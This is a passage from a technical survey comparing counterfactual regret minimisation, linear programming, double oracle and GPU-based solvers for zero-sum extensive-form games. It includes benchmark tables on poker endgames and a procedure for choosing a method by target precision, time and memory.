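An older approach, the double oracle method, restricts the players' choices instead. It solves a restricted game with only a few actions allowed, finds each player's best response in the full game, adds those actions, and repeats until the best responses bring no improvement. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) describes the version for game trees, which solves the restricted game as a sequence-form LP and uses temporary payoffs where that game ends before the full game does. The smaller LP takes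 less memory, but the method still has to search the full game for best responses in every round.

According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the restricted game often stays much smaller than the original, but in the worst case it grows to include every action, even if the equilibrium uses only a few. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the number of rounds can be exponential.

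Certificates need payoff bounds but not a search of the full game, so they also work when the game can be accessed only through a simulator. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, replaced the LP with a regret minimiser and obtained certificates that hold with high probability from complete plays of the game alone. This method converges at about $1/\sqrt{T}$, so it loses the high precision that justifies the LP's memory use.

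## Comparing precision, time and memory before choosing a method

A solver's running time is its setup time plus the number of iterations multiplied by the time per iteration. If a CFR run has a gap of $g$ after time $t$ and a slope of $-s$ on logarithmic axes, it reaches a smaller gap $\varepsilon$ after time

$$t\left(\frac{g}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/s}$$

A linear programming solver takes roughly the same time for a loose target as for a strict one, because simplex ends at an exact corner and the barrier method gains its last digits cheaply. If the solver needs time $L$, CFR is faster for any target above

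$$\varepsilon^* = g\left(\frac{t}{L}\right)^{s}$$

and slower for any target below it. This crossover gap differs between games by many orders of magnitude.

The next table extends a comparison by Zhang and Sandholm, with payoff products ($Ay$ or $A^Tx$) as the main unit of work.

| Method | Iterations for one more digit | Work per iteration | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR variants | up to 100 times as many, often 4 to 20 times in tests | two payoff products, over all terminal histories or, with game-specific shortcuts, only the sequences | a few numbers per sequence, if the program computes payoffs from the rules |
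| Smoothing methods | 10 times as many, or a fixed number with restarts | three or more payoff products | similar to CFR |
| Restarted primal–dual methods | a fixed number that depends on the program | products with the constraint matrix | every nonzero |
| Simplex | no steady rate, and often a few times the number of constraints in total | two sparse systems of equations | every nonzero, plus a factorised basis |
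| Barrier | one or two, and 10 to 100 in total | factorising a matrix with one row per constraint | up to the square of the number of constraints |

### Tests on games stored in full

Zhang and Sandholm timed linear programming against CFR on 13 games, using one processor core and giving every solver the whole payoff matrix. They ran Gurobi with a 30-minute limit. For CFR, they wrote a program that works on any game. They tested CFR+ with linear and with quadratic weights, DCFR and linear CFR, and reported the best of the four. They stopped CFR when it reached the target gap or after two hours, and extrapolated longer times from the convergence plot.

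| Game | Target gap for CFR | Simplex | Barrier | Best CFR variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 9 ranks | 0.0001 | 0.5 s | 0.08 s | 901 s |
| Battleship, 4×3 board | 0.0001 | 81 s | 1.5 s | 4,059 s |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 0.0001 | 0.7 s | 0.39 s | 14 hours (extrapolated) |
| Sheriff, large bribes | 0.0001 | 5.2 s | 67 s | 287 s |
| Goofspiel, 5 ranks | 1.74 | over 30 min | 267 s | 1,081 s |
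| River endgame A | 0.00684 | 295 s | over 30 min | 3.3 hours (extrapolated) |

On every game, at least one of Gurobi's two methods was faster than CFR. On nine-rank Leduc poker, the barrier method was 11,000 times faster. If CFR's gap there were inversely proportional to its running time (a slope of −1), CFR would be faster only for target gaps larger than about 1, which is 10,000 times the gap in the test.

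These gaps are stricter than they look because Zhang and Sandholm scaled the payoff matrix so that its largest entry is 1, and the entries include the probabilities of chance moves. In Kuhn poker, the largest entry is 2 × 1/6, so one unit would be a third of a chip. In river endgame A, where each player starts the hand with 200 big blinds, one unit is 0.075 big blinds, so CFR's target was about 0.0005 big blinds. The loose targets in the last two rows are the gaps that another solver, which avoids factorising matrices, reached after two hours.

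The CFR times are also out of date for some games, because the tests did not include the predictive rule PCFR+. In 2026, Li and Huang compared update rules on a small version of Battleship. After 1,000 alternating iterations, PCFR+ had an exploitability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, against 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ for DCFR, so the Battleship times above probably overstate the time CFR needs today. On Leduc poker, however, DCFR's exploitability was less than a quarter of PCFR+'s.

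### Tests on poker endgames

A general CFR program does much unnecessary work on poker. The best poker programs calculate the payoffs for all pairs of hands together, which cuts the work by a factor of roughly 1,326, the number of possible private hands. They also skip lines of play that the solution does not use. In a second experiment, Zhang and Sandholm ran such a program, with DCFR as its update rule, on eight river endgames from Libratus's matches and on one small turn endgame, which starts a betting round earlier. They gave DCFR as much time as the fastest Gurobi run took, including the time to compress the payoff matrix. All programs used one core.

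| Endgame and Gurobi method | Time | Gurobi: gap in big blinds | Gurobi: memory | DCFR: gap in big blinds | DCFR: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River 1, simplex | 509 s | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 259 MB | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 572 MB |
| River 4, simplex | 389 s | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 249 MB | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 511 MB |
| River 7, simplex | 89 s | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 159 MB | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 389 MB |
| Small turn, barrier | 726 s | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,545 MB | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 133 MB |

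Across the eight river endgames, simplex's final gap was 2,600 to 7,200 times smaller than DCFR's. On the turn endgame, DCFR reached a smaller gap than the barrier method and used about a twelfth of the memory. Simplex reached a gap of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ on that endgame, but it took nearly an hour. DCFR's computed gap later fell below zero there because of rounding.

The DCFR program was built for turn endgames, and Zhang and Sandholm estimate that it used about 20 times more time and memory on river endgames than a program written for the river would have. With that correction, DCFR would have reached its gap on River 1 in 25 seconds instead of 509 and used less memory than simplex. For games without poker-specific shortcuts, they assume that a general DCFR program would be 500 times slower than the poker-specific one. Linear programming consistently beat that hypothetical program, even on the turn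 endgame.

The time needed for an exact solution rises steeply with the number of bet sizes. Farina and Sandholm solved the same river endgames with Libratus's larger menu of bets, using more compact factorisations they derived from the rules of poker. Gurobi took between 7 seconds and 3 hours 17 minutes with the better of their two techniques for each endgame. They also ran DCFR on a laptop graphics processor with the compressed matrices. It reached the precision that poker programs need, 0.1% to 1% of the pot, within six seconds on every endgame and often within two.

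### What graphics processors change

CFR was long a poor fit for graphics processors (GPUs), because each iteration consists of many tiny steps that depend on one another, and starting a step can take longer than the step itself. In *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Juho Kim and Tuomas Sandholm rewrote the iteration as sparse matrix operations, one set for each level of the players' decision trees. On a Battleship game with 52 million nodes, an iteration took 22 milliseconds, about 4,100 times faster than the C++ code in OpenSpiel, a standard library of games. On Kuhn poker, a much smaller game, an iteration took 14 milliseconds, compared with 0.04 milliseconds for OpenSpiel.

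Li and Huang's solver, GPU-CFR, converts the game tree into flat arrays before the first iteration. It processes all positions at the same depth in one batch and records the whole iteration so the processor can replay it with a single command. The table gives milliseconds per iteration. LiteEFG is a single-threaded CPU library. The two GPU solvers ran on the same GPU model.

| Game | Histories | LiteEFG | Kim and Sandholm | GPU-CFR |
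|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 54 | 0.008 | 9.1 | 0.11 |
| Leduc poker | 9,300 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 0.30 |
| Battleship | 209,941 | 81 | 14.4 | 0.38 |
| Hold'em turn subgame | 433,610 | 102 | 11.9 | 0.40 |
| Libratus endgame | 36 million | 13,856 | 11.8 | 13.4 |

GPU time depends mainly on the depth of the game tree until the tree becomes very large, so GPUs help most on large, shallow games. On a game as small as Kuhn poker, a CPU is faster.

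Setup can take longer than solving. On the Libratus endgame, GPU-CFR needed 166 seconds to load the game and 125 seconds to prepare it, but only 13 seconds for 1,000 iterations. Reusing the setup to solve the same tree with different starting hands cut the time for 100 solves from 8.4 hours to 27 minutes.

Memory sets a firmer limit. GPU-CFR reserved about 330 bytes per history on this endgame, so a card with 80 gigabytes could hold about 240 million histories. Kim and Sandholm state that their method does not necessarily let users solve larger games.

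Li and Huang report speed-ups of 30 to 80 times over Kim and Sandholm's solver on eight games. The gain in precision depends on the slope. At a slope of −1/2, running 80 times as many iterations reduces the gap by a factor of √80, or about 9, which is less than one decimal digit. At a slope of −1, it reduces the gap by a factor of 80.

Early slopes can be much steeper than either. On a small river subgame, GPU-CFR's exploitability fell from 0.00547 chips after 1,000 iterations to 0.000143 after 8,000, a slope of about −1.75. Such a run is too short for a reliable forecast, because the clipped and predictive rules kept a steep slope for about 10,000 iterations on the 3×3 game before it flattened towards −1/2. On the much larger Libratus endgame, exploitability after 1,000 iterations was still 10.8 chips, or 2% of the endgame's value.

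GPU runs are also not exactly repeatable, because the order in which the GPU adds numbers varies. Li and Huang repeated identical runs of 1,000 iterations on Leduc poker and the river subgame with four update rules. The final exploitability typically varied by about 3.5%, and in one case by 65%. A user ranking two similar update rules should run each several times, or run both on a CPU with a fixed order of additions.

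### General linear programming solvers on GPUs

Simplex and the barrier method spend much of their time factorising matrices, which is hard to spread over thousands of small cores. PDLP and its successors only need to multiply vectors by the constraint matrix, which GPUs do efficiently.

According to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), researchers long considered first-order methods incapable of high accuracy, but PDLP has performed well in tests. *Restarted Halpern PDHG for Linear Programming* (2024) tests a newer variant on 383 programs, down to a relative error of 10⁻⁸. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) built on that variant in *cuPDLPx* and report speed-ups of 7 to 11.5 times over an earlier GPU version of PDLP. *D-PDLP* (2026) describes a version that uses several GPUs for programs too large for one.

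These figures come from general collections of linear programs rather than games, so it is unclear how the solvers would compare with simplex or CFR on a poker endgame. The reported error measures violations of the optimality conditions, so a user would still have to measure the Nash gap separately. Compressing the payoff matrix should help these solvers as much as it helps simplex, because the time per iteration is proportional to the number of nonzeros.

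### Starting with CFR and finishing with another method

In Zhang and Sandholm's convergence plots, Gurobi starts late, partly because of the compression, then catches up with DCFR and often overtakes it. The simplest way to use both is to run them in parallel on separate cores and stop when either reaches the target precision.

CFR can also make the linear program smaller. The user runs CFR to a moderate gap, keeps only the actions that the average strategies play above a small probability threshold, and solves the linear program for the game restricted to those actions. The user then computes best responses in the full game to find which omitted actions to add back, as in the double oracle method.

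On the 3×3 game, a rough CFR run is enough to set up an exact solution. The game's condition number is 3.3, so a pair of strategies with a gap of 0.01 is at most 0.033 from the equilibrium. The smallest equilibrium probability is 1/12, or about 0.083, so every action has a probability of at least 0.05 in the rough strategies. A cut-off of 0.04 therefore keeps all the actions, and solving the equations gives the exact strategies and the value of 1/4. The regret-matching rules that slow down on this game would need millions of iterations to get within 10⁻⁵ of equilibrium.

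The method works less well on badly conditioned games. In the game with the parameter γ, any ordinary cut-off removes the rarely played third action when γ is one millionth. In the restricted game, the players choose the first two actions in the proportions 2:1, and the best-response check shows that the column player can gain 2γ/3 by switching to the third column. Adding this column makes the third row profitable for the row player, and adding that row restores the full game. Each check must detect a gain of less than one millionth.

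A user can also use CFR's strategies as the starting point for a restarted smoothing method, whose stages can begin from any pair of strategies. *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* notes that methods using second derivatives converge rapidly near a solution in ordinary convex problems, which makes them natural candidates for reaching high precision.

### A decision procedure

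1. **Set the target.** Convert it to a Nash gap in the game's own payoff units. If the game is a simplification of a larger one, there is no point in a gap far below the error that the simplification causes.
2. **Count the sequences and the payoff nonzeros.** CFR's memory depends mainly on the sequences, and a linear program's on the nonzeros. At about 90 bytes per nonzero, simplex needs nine gigabytes for 100 million of them.
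3. **If there are at most a few million nonzeros, use linear programming for any target.** Try both simplex and the barrier method, because either can be a hundred times faster than the other.
4. **If there are more, try to compress the matrix.** Poker compresses well, and so do games whose payoffs depend on a few totals. Then estimate the crossover gap, and use CFR for targets above it and linear programming for targets below it.
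5. **If compression fails but the tree fits in memory, run CFR, on a GPU if the tree is large.** Try both DCFR and PCFR+ with alternating updates. In Li and Huang's tests on 12 games, each was best on six. An alternating iteration costs about twice as much as a simultaneous one, but it was still worth the cost in 41 of 48 comparisons. Measure the slope over a tenfold increase in iterations and forecast the time to the target.
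6. **If the forecast is too long, change the method.** The options include a rule whose latest strategy converges linearly, a linear program restricted to the actions that CFR uses, and a certificate that covers only part of the tree.
7. **If the tree does not fit in memory, sample it, split it across machines or simplify it.** The achievable precision is then usually limited to a few digits.

### One river endgame

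River 1 has a pot of five big blinds, 95,220 sequences and 58.7 million nonzero payoff entries. CFR stores two 64-bit numbers per sequence, which take only 1.5 megabytes, so memory doesn't limit it. Simplex without compression takes 48 minutes and 5.6 gigabytes of memory.

If the target is an exploitability of 0.1% of the pot, which is 0.005 big blinds or a Nash gap of 0.01, CFR is the right choice. DCFR's measured gap of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ was already about 50 times smaller than that, and a well-tuned program would finish in seconds.

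For stricter targets, the table assumes a program written for river endgames that reaches the measured gap in 25 seconds on one core.

| Target gap in big blinds | DCFR, slope −1 | DCFR, slope −1/2 | Compression and simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 53 seconds | 112 seconds | 8.5 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9 minutes | 3.1 hours | 8.5 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 hours | 13 days | 8.5 minutes |
| 10⁻⁷ | 15 hours | 3.6 years | 8.5 minutes |

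The crossover is at a gap of about 10⁻⁵ for a slope of −1 and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for a slope of −1/2. If a GPU made DCFR 80 times faster, these gaps would fall to about 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. Faster compression would raise them. The greedy factorisation took 145 of the 509 seconds, whereas Farina and Sandholm's techniques take less than a second even on the version with more bet sizes.

### A game too large to store

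Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets and far more terminal histories, each of which would need an entry in a linear program. That program would be too large for simplex or the barrier method. Sampling noise would make it hard for Monte Carlo CFR to reach a target of 1 mbb/g, which leaves CFR+ on many machines.

According to Kim and Sandholm, Bowling and colleagues split the game into a trunk, which covered the first two betting rounds, and many subgames. In each iteration, the machine with the trunk sent the other machines the probabilities of reaching each subgame, waited for them to return the subgames' values, and then finished its own update. Kim and Sandholm suggest that each machine could also use their GPU method.

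The regrets and average strategy of one subgame would take about 2.4 gigabytes uncompressed, which fits on a single GPU. But a solver that stores every history separately, as GPU-CFR does, would need terabytes for the same subgame, because one information set on the last betting round can contain 990 opposing hands. To fit the subgame on one GPU, the solver would need to use the poker-specific calculation that handles all pairs of hands together.

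The original run took 68.5 days. On the same machines, one more digit of precision would take about 1.9 years in total if the log-log slope of error against time is −1, and about 19 years if it is −1/2.
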